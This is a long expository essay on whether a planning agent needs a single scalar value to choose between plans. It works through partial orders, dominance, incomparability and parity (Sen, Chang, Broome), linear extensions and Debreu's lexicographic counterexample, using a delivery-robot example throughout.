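# Does choosing between plans require a single number? Scalar values, total orders and partial orders

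## The claim that choosing between plans needs a single number

Planning means working out what would happen under several courses of action before carrying out one of them. People plan, some animals seem to, and so do many robots and game-playing programs. Here, a plan is a course of action together with its predicted results. An agent can usually carry out only one of the plans it has thought of, so it has to compare them. Most planning software gives each plan a scalar value, which is a single real number, and carries out the plan with the highest value.

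A common argument holds that choosing between plans requires giving each plan a single number. The opposing view is that a ranking would do just as well, perhaps even one in which some plans are neither above nor below each other. The disagreement matters when plans differ in several respects, such as when one is safer but slower than another. To combine safety and speed into one number, somebody has to decide how much speed a given amount of safety is worth, and often nobody has a good answer.

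### Byrnes's argument and the reply to it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in how the brain makes decisions, put the argument for numbers in January 2021 in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a blog post that he marked as brainstorming. The brain, on his account, rolls out several possible thoughts, actions or plans and then has to decide which is better. "You need a scalar to enable that comparison," he wrote. (He allowed in passing that the value might sometimes be a probability distribution over numbers, and set the complication aside.)

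Byrnes's second argument was about how an agent learns which plans to think of. He also proposed giving an AI system a separate value for each component of its reward. But the system would still add these values up to compare two plans, so it would choose between them using one number per plan.

A commenter objected that the comparison probably needs "a total order (or at least a join in your partial order)". A total order ranks every pair of items, a partial order may leave some pairs unranked, and a join is the lowest item that ranks at least as high as both members of a pair. The integers and the real numbers are convenient because they have a natural total order, but the commenter thought one could find a total order from a partial order in more or less any space of values. The commenter was not sure that any of this was important.

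Byrnes agreed, and said he should have written that there is "no plausibly useful & practical scheme that is fundamentally different from scalars", or at least none he could think of.

In his short, friendly reply, Byrnes concedes a good deal. He had first claimed that comparison, by its nature, requires a scalar. His second claim is about engineering, and he supports it by saying that he had not come across an alternative. One could accept the second claim and still think the first plainly false.

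### Where the number comes from

A roll-out is a simulation of what would happen if an agent carried out a plan. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot in which one neural network proposes several action sequences based on the robot's current observations and its instruction. A world model, a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings, then rolls out each sequence and scores it against the target. The robot executes the best-scoring sequence and observes again.

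*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a planner of this kind. The controller generates a batch of random action sequences. For each sequence the world model predicts the state of the world at every step, and a learned reward model attaches a number to that step. Writing $s_{it}$ for the predicted state and $a_{it}$ for the action at step $t$ of plan $i$, the score of the plan is

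$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat r(s_{it}, a_{it}),$$

where $H$ marks the end of the roll-out. The controller picks the plan with the largest $R_i$.

The formula contains two quantities that are easy to confuse: the reward $\hat r$ for a single step and the value of the whole plan. A plan that earns −1, −1 and +10 over three steps has a value of 8, even though two of its steps are unpleasant. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, the first post in a later series, Byrnes gives the example of a hungry person who can find the idea of walking to get candy attractive without enjoying the walk. His argument about comparing plans concerns the value of the whole plan, not the reward for its first step.

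A plan's value can also depend on what happens after the simulation stops, and roll-outs are often short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports a test on tasks lasting up to 100 steps. When the planner received only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions, it succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step roll-outs and 36% with thirty-step ones. Observing the real outcome and replanning after every step raised the five-step figure only to 30%, because the planner was still comparing a short simulated stretch with a distant target. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that long roll-outs can do harm while the world model is still immature.

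So some planners add an estimate of the future beyond the roll-out. *FlowMPC* (2026) describes a planner for robot arms that scores each candidate as

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \hat r_{t+h} + \hat Q,$$

where $\hat Q$ estimates the value still to come from the state in which the roll-out ends. The recipe is more elaborate than a plain sum of rewards, but its output has the same form. Each plan gets one number, and the planner computes that number from the plan alone, without looking at any of the others. The comparison comes afterwards and is trivial.

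The last step, picking the plan with the largest score, depends only on the order of the scores. If three plans score 40, 12 and 3, the robot carries out the first, and it would do the same if the scores were 3, 2 and 1. This is why the commenter's objection is a good one. Some planners do use the sizes of the scores at an earlier stage. The planner in *FlowMPC* reweights its candidates according to their scores before choosing an action, so a wide lead affects the search differently from a narrow one.

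### Rankings with gaps

The notation $x \succ y$ means that plan $x$ ranks above plan $y$. A partial order must satisfy two conditions: no plan ranks above itself, and if $x \succ y$ and $y \succ z$, then $x \succ z$. Together these conditions rule out cycles in the ranking, and the definition requires no other consistency. A total order also requires that, for any two different plans, either $x \succ y$ or $y \succ x$.

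Two plans can have the same score, so scalars do not always give a total order in this strict sense. Mathematicians call a complete ranking that allows ties a total preorder. The difference matters little for a planner, which can break ties arbitrarily.

Suppose a delivery robot has simulated four plans for getting a parcel across town. It scores each plan on care for the cargo and on speed, with higher scores being better.

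| Plan | Care for the cargo | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a value vector, a list with one number for each thing that matters. Even if the robot's owner has not said how to trade care against speed, it is safe to rank one plan above another if the first is no worse on either value and better on at least one. The first plan is then said to dominate the second. B dominates D because B scores 6 on both values and D scores 5 on both.

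The rule ranks no other pair. A is gentler but slower than D, and C is faster but rougher than D. Among A, B and C, a faster plan is always rougher. Five of the six pairs are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither plan ranks above the other and the two are not equally good.

The last clause of that definition is needed because a small improvement to one of two equally good plans makes it the better plan, but the same improvement can leave incomparable plans incomparable. Suppose the robot simply added the two values. The totals would be 11 for A, 12 for B, 11 for C and 10 for D, so A and C would tie. Raising A's speed from 2 to 3 would then put it ahead of C, 12 to 11. Under the dominance rule, A and C stay incomparable after the same improvement, because A at (9,3) is still gentler than C and still slower.

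A and C are incomparable because the available reasons do not put either one above the other, not because care and speed have different units. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose the banana, although no common unit measures both fruits. The robot likewise needs no exchange rate between care and speed to prefer B to D. Sen adds that incomparability can arise in two ways. The chooser may lack information or not have finished thinking, in which case a ranking may emerge later. Or the chooser may have thought the matter through and concluded that the options cannot be ranked.

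### Undominated and best

When a ranking leaves some pairs of plans unranked, "the top plan" can mean two things. A plan is undominated if no available plan ranks above it. A plan is best if it is at least as good as every other available plan. Sen calls these plans "maximal" and "optimal", and his lecture largely argues against the assumption that a choice is not properly reasoned without an optimal option.

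A best plan is always undominated, but when some plans are incomparable, an undominated plan may not be best. In the robot's case, A, B and C are undominated and D is dominated, but none of the four is best. B has respectable scores on both values, but it is incomparable with A and C, so it is not at least as good as either. If B and D were the only plans, B would be best, even though B itself would not have changed.

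The distinction disappears in a complete ranking, because every pair is either ranked or tied, so if nothing ranks above B, B is at least as good as everything else. Anyone who works only with scalars therefore never encounters the difference, and will tend to treat "the robot must pick a plan that nothing beats" and "the robot must pick the best plan" as the same requirement. Byrnes's argument requires a comparison that decides "which is better". The dominance rule doesn't decide this between A and C, though it does exclude D.

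### Three things "need" could mean

The claim that a planner needs a scalar could be a claim about logic, about mathematics or about engineering.

As a claim about logic, the claim means that an agent cannot choose between plans at all unless each plan has a number. One coherent procedure that works without numbers is enough to refute this. Suppose the robot has a list that reads B, A, C, D and is told to carry out the first plan on it that is still available. It will choose every time without using a score. The case is harder when the robot has no list, only the dominance rule, which leaves A, B and C incomparable.

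The mathematical claim, that numbers and rankings are interchangeable, is true for a finite list like this one. Counting how many plans each plan ranks above gives B 3, A 2, C 1 and D 0. (The claim can fail for infinite collections of plans, because some total orders cannot be faithfully represented by real numbers.) A defender of scalars might conclude that the list is really a set of numbers, but these numbers are calculated from the finished ranking, so they cannot be what made the comparison possible. The planners described above instead score the plans first and derive the ranking from the scores.

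The commenter also suggested that one can get a total order out of a partial one, but the exchange did not mention that this can change what the robot does. The list B, A, C, D keeps the one ranking the robot started with, B above D. It also puts A above C, a ranking that somebody added without any support from the table of values. A robot with the completed list will turn down C whenever A is available, while a robot with the original partial order has no reason to. The total order therefore does more than restate the partial one.

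The remaining claim is the engineering one Byrnes fell back on, that any useful and practical scheme will turn out to be scalars or something close to them. No proof can settle this, and much depends on what "fundamentally different" rules out. If every complete ranking of a finite set counts as scalars, the claim is safe but has hardly any content. It becomes interesting if it means that agents that work well compute a number for each plan separately and choose the plan with the highest number. A counterexample to that version would be a working system that compares plans directly, value by value, and never forms a total, or one that leaves A, B and C incomparable and picks one anyway, with drawbacks its users will accept.

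## Picking one plan when some cannot be ranked

The dominance rule leaves the delivery robot with three plans, A, B and C, for delivering one parcel. The robot could choose one at random. This doesn't require scores, but there must be at least one undominated plan, and the robot must be able to find it by comparing plans two at a time.

### Some plan is always undominated

If the list of plans is finite and the ranking contains no cycles, the robot can always find a plan with nothing ranked above it. It starts from any plan and moves to a higher-ranked one whenever there is one. It can never return to a plan it has left, because that would complete a cycle. Since the list is finite, the robot must eventually reach a plan with nothing above it and stop. Starting from D, it moves to B and stops. Starting from A, B or C, it stays where it is.

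The proof uses neither numbers nor transitivity, but it needs the ranking to have no cycles and the list of plans to be finite. If X ranks above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, every plan has another above it. If the list is infinite, the agent may keep moving to a better plan forever, like a robot that can always find a slightly faster route. Scores would not help that robot, because they would have no maximum either. When both conditions hold, an agent with gaps in its ranking always has a sensible plan to carry out, and it doesn't need a number for each plan to choose one.

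### A scan that keeps a champion

Comparing every pair of 100 candidate plans takes 4,950 comparisons, but a planner can pick one with 99. It makes the first plan the champion, compares each later plan with the current champion, and replaces the champion only if the new plan ranks strictly above it. After the last comparison, it carries out the champion.

With scalar values this is how most programs find a maximum. It also works with a partial order, in the sense that it always ends on an undominated plan. Suppose the scan ends with W as champion and some plan X ranks above W. X did not come after W, because it would have replaced W. So X came earlier, and there are two possibilities:

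- X was itself champion for a while. Each new champion ranks above the one before, so by transitivity W ranks above X, which contradicts the supposition.
- X failed to replace some earlier champion V. But W ranks above V, through the chain of champions, and X ranks above W. So X ranks above V and would have replaced it.

The plan the scan ends on can depend on the order in which the plans arrive. If the robot's plans arrive in the order A, B, C, D, then A becomes champion and nothing replaces it, because A is incomparable with all the others. If they arrive in the order D, A, B, C, then D remains champion after the comparison with A, B replaces D, and B remains champion after the comparison with C. The robot carries out A in the first case and B in the second, even though the plans and their values are the same. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 end with B, 6 with A and 6 with C. B wins most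 often because it wins when D comes first as well as when B does.

Transitivity matters here, although it did not matter for the existence proof. Suppose the owner has told the robot that P is better than Q and that Q is better than R, and the robot stores these two answers without inferring that P is better than R. The plans arrive in the order R, P, Q. The robot keeps R when P arrives, because no stored answer ranks that pair, and then replaces R with Q. The scan ends on Q, which the owner ranked below P. A second pass that starts with Q as champion would find P. In general, the robot can repeat the scan until a full pass leaves the champion unchanged.

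### Any single choice can be given a scalar

Any choice by anyone, even one made by lot, can be described afterwards as maximizing a number. If the robot carries out A, a defender of scalars can assign 1 to A and 0 to every other plan, then say that the robot was maximizing that number all along. But these numbers, like the ones read off a finished ranking, come too late to guide the choice, and they can't be used to predict the next one.

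The defender's claim becomes more specific when the same scores have to fit several choices. Suppose the scan picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday because the plans arrived in a different order. Fixed scores can fit both choices only if A and B tie for the top score and the order of arrival breaks the tie. The defender is then committed to the hypothesis that A and B, which seem impossible to rank against each other, are actually tied. Changing the list of plans can test this.

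### Choosing from longer and shorter lists

For a list $S$, write

$$M(S) = \{x \in S : \text{there is no } y \in S \text{ with } y \succ x\}.$$

These are the undominated plans, which Sen calls maximal. Sen argues for choosing from this set when no optimal plan exists, partly because decisions have deadlines. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) notes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. The case for choosing a maximal plan also holds when they have finished. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may be unable to rank the two options after all the reasoning he can manage, but he can still sensibly choose either one over any option that is worse than both.

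Choice theorists use two conditions to distinguish this kind of choice from choice by a complete ranking. Under property alpha, a plan in $M(S)$ stays in when other plans are removed from the list. A partial order always satisfies alpha, because removing plans cannot put anything new above those that remain. Under property beta, if two plans are both in $M(S)$, adding more plans either keeps both in or puts both out. A complete ranking satisfies beta, because any new plan that ranks above one of two tied plans also ranks above the other. Conversely, if the stock of plans is finite, any choice rule that satisfies both conditions comes from a complete ranking, with ties allowed.

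A partial order that leaves some plans unranked fails beta. When the options are A and B, neither plan dominates the other. Adding A+, a version of A with speed 3 instead of 2 and so a score of (9,3), eliminates A because A+ dominates it. B remains because A+ is still slower than B. *Optimization and Maximization*, by David Gray, gives a teaching example with the same form. The options are saving a human life, winning a sum of money and winning a slightly larger sum. Someone who cannot rank saving the life against either sum will discard the smaller sum when the larger one is available, but will keep saving the life as an option.

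Alpha and beta, as stated here, concern the whole set of undominated plans, but a robot carries out only one. Suppose it picks a single plan from every list drawn from a finite stock, and removing plans it did not pick never changes its pick. Then its picks follow a total order, even if nobody gave it one. Whichever plan it picks from any three, it must also pick over each of the other two alone, so its choices between pairs cannot form a cycle of three. A ranking of every pair with no such cycle is a total order, and numbers can represent any finite total order. This is a better argument for scalars than the claim that comparison requires them. A robot can avoid acting like a maximizer only if something besides the list affects its pick, such as chance or the order of arrival, or if removing a plan it did not pick sometimes changes its pick.

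### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use the pattern with A, B and A+ to test whether two options are equally good. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. For a robot that follows the dominance rule, A+ is not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. The robot never carries out A when A+ is available, but if B comes first in the scan, it keeps B when A+ arrives. Fixed scores that are equal for A and B cannot explain both facts.

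The premises of the test are a matter of arithmetic for the robot, but for people they rest on judgement. Chang's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher. Neither seems better, and an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer does not seem to change that. A sceptic can say that one career really is better, or that they are exactly equal, and that the chooser cannot tell. Chang answers with a case about taste, where it is harder to believe that the chooser cannot tell which option they find better. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee.

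Many philosophers conclude that options which pass the test are incomparable, but Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation parity. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative either. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang's premise is that one small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair like this incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the next sculptor up, and with each one after that, including Michelangelo.

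Chang restricts the premise to cases where one can balance the different respects against each other, and explicitly excludes rules like dominance. The robot's plans show why. Plan B scores (6,6). If A's speed rises one point at a time, A is incomparable with B at (9,3), (9,4) and (9,5), but the next point takes A to (9,6), where it dominates B. So on Chang's account, the dominance rule makes A and B incomparable. They could be on a par only for someone who had weighed care against speed and still found that neither plan was better and that the two were not equal.

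Suppose each plan gets a range of numbers instead of a single number, and one plan ranks above another only when its whole range lies higher. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that such ranges cannot represent parity. They also cannot represent the robot's dominance ranking, in which A+ ranks above A and B ranks above D, but A+ is incomparable with D and B with A. Because A+ does not rank above D, the bottom of A+'s range is no higher than the top of D's, which is below the bottom of B's. A's range lies below A+'s, so it also lies below B's, and B would have to rank above A even though the two are incomparable.

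### Are the hard cases just vague?

The philosopher John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, had already proposed a different explanation, which is that it can be vague whether one option is better than another, as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Suppose the owner compares B with versions of the gentle plan that all score 9 on care, with speeds from 0 to 6. The owner would presumably say that B is better than a version that hardly moves and worse than one that matches B's speed. For some speeds in between, the owner cannot say which is better. It may be vague whether those versions are better than B, or they may be definitely not better, definitely not worse and definitely not equal to it.

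Broome argues for vagueness using what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is false that B is better than some version, and not false that the version is better than B, then the version is better. He defends it with a thought experiment about a prize for the greater of two people, Exe and Wye. Suppose it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is. The prize should obviously go to Exe, and that could hardly be obvious unless Exe were greater. The principle implies that any stretch of definite incomparability would have perfectly sharp edges. At a blurred upper edge, it would be false that B is better and unclear whether the version is better, so the principle would make the version definitely better. Since nobody can locate sharp edges, Broome concludes that the whole stretch is vague.

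The philosopher Luke Elson gives a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Someone choosing a holiday destination prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But on some acceptable ways of drawing the line, France is not large either, so the two are equally good. Broome accepts the counterexample in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, but holds that the principle may well be true in common cases.

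The vagueness view does not depend entirely on the collapsing principle. Broome's later case also relies on gradation. Where it is unclear which plan is better, a faster version of the gentle plan ought to have a stronger claim to be better than B than a slower version has. Vagueness can explain this, because the faster version beats B on more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view without the collapsing principle. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) argues that Chang's series of sculptors relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the paradox of removing a pile of sand grain by grain relies on the vagueness of "heap".

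Chang replies in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that an arbitrary ruling can settle a vague case but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether a man is bald, one can close the question by stipulating that he is. But if someone stipulates that a career in banking is better than one in interior design, Chang argues, the question of which is better stays open. This seems right about careers, but it is less clear that it refutes Broome, since a person may go on asking a question that has no definite answer.

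For one delivery, neither view gives the robot a reason to carry out A rather than B. The views differ on what it would mean to fill the gap in the ranking. If "better" is vague, a robot that adopts a complete ranking might only be making a vague word precise, provided the ranking is one of the acceptable ones. If Chang is right, a complete ranking will still not settle which plan is better. On both accounts, there is also more to being better than dominance. Broome regards the corresponding rule for comparing people's welfare, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, as a sufficient test for "better", not a definition.

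### Rules for picking

In an old philosophical story, Buridan's ass stands between two haystacks, cannot work out which is better, and starves. Sen comments that eating from either stack would have been better than starving, so the ass had good reason to go to one of them. Broome likewise considers the paralysis a failure of rationality.

Starving is a dominated option, so any rule that picks an undominated one avoids it. But such a rule could let the delivery robot stay at the depot. A parcel that never leaves is not damaged, so staying put might score (10,0), and no plan in the table of values dominates that. To prevent this, the owner has to count delivery itself as one of the things that matter, or rule out plans below some minimum speed.

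With staying put excluded, the robot could use any of the following rules. The threshold is 5 on each value. The second criterion is energy use, which the owner cares about only when care and speed do not settle the choice. A uses 3 units, B uses 4, C uses 5 and D uses 1.

| Rule | What the robot carries out | Does a scalar come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an undominated plan at random | A, B or C, with equal chances | No |
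| Keep the default unless a plan ranks above it | The default, or B if the default is D | No |
| Take the first plan that meets every threshold | B or D, whichever comes first | Yes, a pass-or-fail score |
| Search further | Depends on what turns up | No |
| Pick the undominated plan that uses least energy | A | For energy only |
| Ask the owner | Whatever the owner names | Not in the robot, at first |

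Picking at random is different from scoring A, B and C equally. Suppose A+, an improved version of A, replaces A on the list. With random picking, A+ still has one chance in three. If the three plans had scored equally, A+ would now win every time. Random picking gives each plan an equal chance, if that matters, but it makes the robot hard to predict, and a series of random picks can leave the robot with a worse plan than one it gave up.

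Keeping the default is the same as running the champion scan with the default placed first. It makes the robot's choices steadier, and it suits cases where switching has disadvantages that the values leave out. However, whoever sets the default nearly decides the plan. A robot that starts with C will keep driving fast and rough until it is offered a plan that improves speed or gentleness without worsening the other.

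The threshold rule comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, who argued in 1955 that people seldom have the knowledge or time to find the best option and that they look for one that is good enough. Where several things matter, the option has to reach an acceptable level on each. Simon later called this satisficing. The rule doesn't require deciding how much speed is worth how much care, because no amount of speed makes up for a failing score on care. Still, the robot checks separately whether each plan passes, and the result can be written as 1 or 0, which is a very coarse scalar. Because B and D both pass, a robot that considers D first will carry it out and never discover that B is better on both values. Removing dominated plans first would prevent this, but the robot would then have to generate the whole list, and avoiding that was much of the rule's appeal. Thresholds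 can also be too high. If both are set at 7, no plan passes, and the owner has to lower one of them, which means deciding whether to accept less care or less speed.

Searching further may solve the problem. A new plan at (9,8) would dominate all four and be the best plan, without anyone having to weigh care against speed. But the search might just as well find a plan at (7,5), which is incomparable with A, B and C, leaving the robot with four undominated plans instead of three. Sen observes that advice to get more information does not answer the question of what to do when the decision is due now. So a robot that searches also needs a rule for choosing a plan when the search ends.

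Adding energy use as a second criterion settles the choice in favour of A, but it can also make the robot's choices between pairs of plans cyclic. Neither A nor D dominates the other, so the robot picks D, which uses less energy. Between A and B, it picks A for the same reason. Between B and D, it picks B, because B dominates D. The robot therefore chooses D over A, A over B and B over D, and no single score per plan can describe these choices. Neither dominance nor energy use contains a cycle on its own, but applying one after the other produces one. A criterion that agrees with dominance avoids this. For instance, the robot could pick the plan whose worse value is highest. The worse values are 2 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 5 for D, so it would pick B without needing to check for dominance. The choice would then depend entirely on a single number per plan, which treats a point of care as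 comparable with a point of speed.

One option is to ask the owner, who may be better placed to decide. Steven LaValle (2020), in *Multiple-Robot Optimality*, describes two robots that need to use the same narrow corridor. In one undominated plan the first robot waits, and in the other the second robot does. Averaging the waiting times gives both plans the same score, which provides no basis for choosing between them and doesn't show which robot waits. LaValle suggests presenting both plans, so that a scheduler whose priorities change can switch from one to the other without planning again. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, includes human supervision in a similar list of options for AI systems, and concedes that none of them is ideal.

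An owner who has to answer the same question every morning will soon want the robot to remember the answers. Suppose the owner says one day that C is better than A, and another day that A is better than B. The robot already ranks B above D, so it can now rank all four plans as C, A, B, D and no longer needs to ask about them.

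## Turning a partial order into a total order

The owner's two answers let the robot rank all four plans. If the owner had answered differently, the robot could still have reached a complete ranking, perhaps after another question or two. The commenter who replied to Byrnes was right to think that something like this holds in general. Edward Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order has a linear extension, which is a total order that keeps every existing ranking and fills in the missing ones. But a partial order usually has many linear extensions, and the theorem doesn't determine which one to use. Some total orders also can't be represented by real numbers.

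### Building a ranking from the top

For a finite list of plans, the proof is a procedure for building the total order. The robot finds an undominated plan, which every finite list contains, and moves it to the end of a new list. It repeats this until the old list is empty. If X ranks above Y in the partial order, X ends up above Y in the new list, because Y is dominated as long as X is on the old list. Different runs can produce different orders, such as A, C, B, D and B, D, C, A. Programmers call this procedure topological sorting and use it to schedule tasks that depend on one another. It is fast because the work grows in proportion to the number of plans and recorded rankings.

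A planner that keeps thinking of new plans can insert each one into its existing list without reordering the rest. By transitivity, every plan ranked above the new plan is also ranked above every plan ranked below the new plan. The list therefore already has the first group above the second, and the new plan can go anywhere between them.

### Infinitely many plans

An infinite list may have no undominated plan to start from, so the general proof adds rankings one pair at a time. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970), a textbook on the mathematics of preference, gives the details. If a partial order leaves $x$ and $y$ unranked, we can put $x$ above $y$. By transitivity, $x$ and everything above it must then rank above $y$ and everything below it. This could create a cycle only if $y$ already ranked above $x$, but the two were unranked. In the robot's case, putting A above B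 also puts A above D. The same argument allows us to put $y$ above $x$ instead.

If infinitely many pairs are unranked, ranking them one by one would never finish. The proof instead uses all the partial orders that contain the original one. A chain is a collection of these orders in which, of any two, one contains the other. Combining all the rankings in a chain gives another partial order, because any two of those rankings already occur together in some member of the chain, which is free of contradictions. By Zorn's lemma, a standard assumption of set theory, at least one of the partial orders therefore cannot be extended. That order must be total, because any unranked pair could still be ranked, which would extend the order.

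Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can select a member from each, even if no rule specifies which. A proof that uses the lemma shows that a total order exists without giving a way to compute it. Some such assumption is needed to prove the theorem for every partial order. For example, given infinitely many pairs of identical socks with no ranking among them, a total order of all the socks would select the higher-ranked sock from each pair, and ordinary set theory without the axiom cannot prove that such a selection exists.

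This is rarely a problem for a planner. The recipe above handles finite lists, and insertion handles plans that arrive one after another. Even the dominance rule on all pairs of real numbers has a simple linear extension, such as ranking by care and breaking ties by speed. The difficulty for a programmer is that other formulas also extend the rule and give different rankings.

### Twelve rankings of four plans

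Four plans can be ranked in 24 orders. The robot's partial order only ranks B above D, which is true of half of them, so it has 12 linear extensions. B comes first in six of these, because A, C and D can follow it in any order. A comes first in three, because B must still come before D among the remaining plans. C comes first in three for the same reason, and D never comes first because B is always above it.

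The recipe can begin with any undominated plan, so each of A, B and C is at the top of some extension. For a single delivery, knowing that a total order exists therefore rules out no plans that the dominance rule hadn't already ruled out. The theorem guarantees that the robot can have a complete ranking, but whoever chooses the ranking also chooses the plan. A fixed ranking does keep the robot's choices consistent from one delivery to the next, unlike random picking.

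Selecting one of the 12 rankings at random is biased towards B. B comes first in half of them, whereas a robot that picks at random among the undominated plans carries out B a third of the time. The difference is due to D, a plan the robot would never carry out. If the robot ranked only A, B and C, each would come first in two of the six possible rankings. D must go below B, which leaves three places for it when B is first, two when B is second and one when B is last, so adding D turns the two rankings with B first into six of the 12.

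The number of extensions also grows very quickly. Twenty mutually incomparable plans have about 2.4 quintillion extensions. Counting the extensions of an arbitrary partial order exactly is intractable, but random sampling can give good estimates.

### Would a join be enough?

The commenter also suggested using the join, which is the lowest pair of scores at least as high as those of every plan being compared. For A at (9,2) and B at (6,6), the join is (9,6). No available plan is that gentle and that fast, so the join doesn't give the robot a plan to carry out. The same is true of the join of A, B and C, which is (9,8).

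The suggestion works better if the join has to be one of the available plans. Suppose the robot finds a route that scores (9,8). This route is the join of any two of A, B and C, and it is at least as good as everything else on the list. More generally, if every pair on a finite list has a join on the list, the robot can keep taking joins until it reaches a plan that is at least as good as all the others, without ever ranking A against B. So joins can replace a total order only when a best plan exists, and in that case the choice is easy anyway.

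### From a total order to a number

For a finite list, each plan's score can be the number of plans it ranks above. Fishburn gives a method that also works for countable collections, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. The first plan gets a score of 0. If the $m$-th plan ranks above all the earlier ones, it gets $m$, and if it ranks below all of them, it gets $-m$. If it falls between two earlier plans, it gets a fraction between their scores. Such a fraction always exists, because there is a fraction between any two different fractions.

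Suppose the robot uses the owner's ranking C, A, B, D and scores the plans one at a time in alphabetical order. It gives A 0, B −2, C 3 and D −4. It could give −1 to a fifth plan that belongs between A and B without changing the old scores. If it scored the plans in the order D, C, B, A instead, it could give D 0, C 2, B 1 and A 1.5. Both sets of scores represent the same ranking, so the size of the gap between two plans' scores means nothing.

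The method fails for some larger collections. The standard example is lexicographic order, which ranks by the most important value and uses later values only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second. If care comes first and speed second, and both can be any real number, then no real-valued score represents the order, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

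Suppose there were such a score, $u$. For each level of care $c$, the plan $(c,1)$ ranks above $(c,0)$, so $u(c,1) > u(c,0)$. The two scores mark out an interval

$$I(c) = [\,u(c,0),\ u(c,1)\,].$$

If $c' > c$ is a higher level of care, then $(c',0)$ ranks above $(c,1)$ because care comes first, so $u(c',0) > u(c,1)$. All of $I(c')$ therefore lies above all of $I(c)$, and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and different levels of care have different fractions. But there are uncountably many levels of care and only countably many fractions, so $u$ cannot exist.

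The proof uses only the speeds 0 and 1, so even a yes-or-no tie-breaker rules out a score. According to Fishburn, a score exists exactly when there is a countable set of landmark plans such that, whenever one plan ranks above another and neither is a landmark, some landmark lies between them. The fractions are such a set for the real numbers. Lexicographic order would need separate landmarks for every level of care, which is too many for a countable set.

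A single number can represent lexicographic order if it need not be real. Rizza studies scores in number systems larger than the real numbers and finds very simple scores for lexicographic order, mostly without the axiom of choice. Such systems can contain an infinitesimal $\epsilon$, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The score $c + \epsilon s$ then ranks plans by care $c$ first, and by speed $s$ only when care is equal. However, this score is hardly simpler than the pair $(c, s)$ it encodes.

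### Does Debreu's example matter to a robot?

If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the robot can reproduce lexicographic order with a single number, 11 × care + speed, which gives 101 for A, 72 for B, 60 for D and 41 for C. This works because an extra point of care adds 11, while a difference in speed can change the total by at most 10. If the scores come in tenths, the weight on care has to exceed 100, and finer steps require still larger weights. If care can be any real number, no weight is large enough, because for any weight some differences in care are too small to outweigh a difference in speed.

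*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that plan continuous movements. It proves the same impossibility for lists of costs, where lower is better, and concludes that no method that turns the costs into one number can guarantee the lexicographically best movement. This conclusion holds for a formula fixed before anyone knows which movements the robot will compare. Once a planner has simulated a finite batch of movements, it can always find scores that rank them in lexicographic order.

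Their informal explanation is that a real number has too little "bandwidth" for more than one continuous cost. This is misleading, because a single real number can hold two others without loss. Take a care score of 0.47 and a speed score of 0.83 and alternate their digits to get 0.4873. With a fixed convention for numbers that have two decimal forms, different pairs always give different results, and a plan that dominates another always gets the higher number. So the dominance rule on pairs of real numbers has a linear extension that a scalar can represent, even though lexicographic order, another linear extension of the same rule, has no scalar. (The ranking is a strange one. It compares the first digit of care, then the first digit of speed, then the second digit of care, and few owners would want it.)

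On a digital computer, whether a single number can represent a lexicographic order depends on how many bits it has. If care and speed are 64-bit whole numbers, writing one after the other gives a 128-bit number that contains the same information as the pair. Sorting plans by this number sorts them lexicographically. A 64-bit score has too few possible values to do this.

Razzaq and colleagues point out that, in practice, two simulated movements almost never have exactly the same cost, so lower-priority costs are rarely used to break a tie. They therefore treat small differences as ties. For the delivery robot, their rule would find the highest care score on the list, keep every plan within a tolerance of that score, and pick the fastest of those. This works well with two values, because the chosen plan has a care score within the tolerance of the best one, apart from any error in the search.

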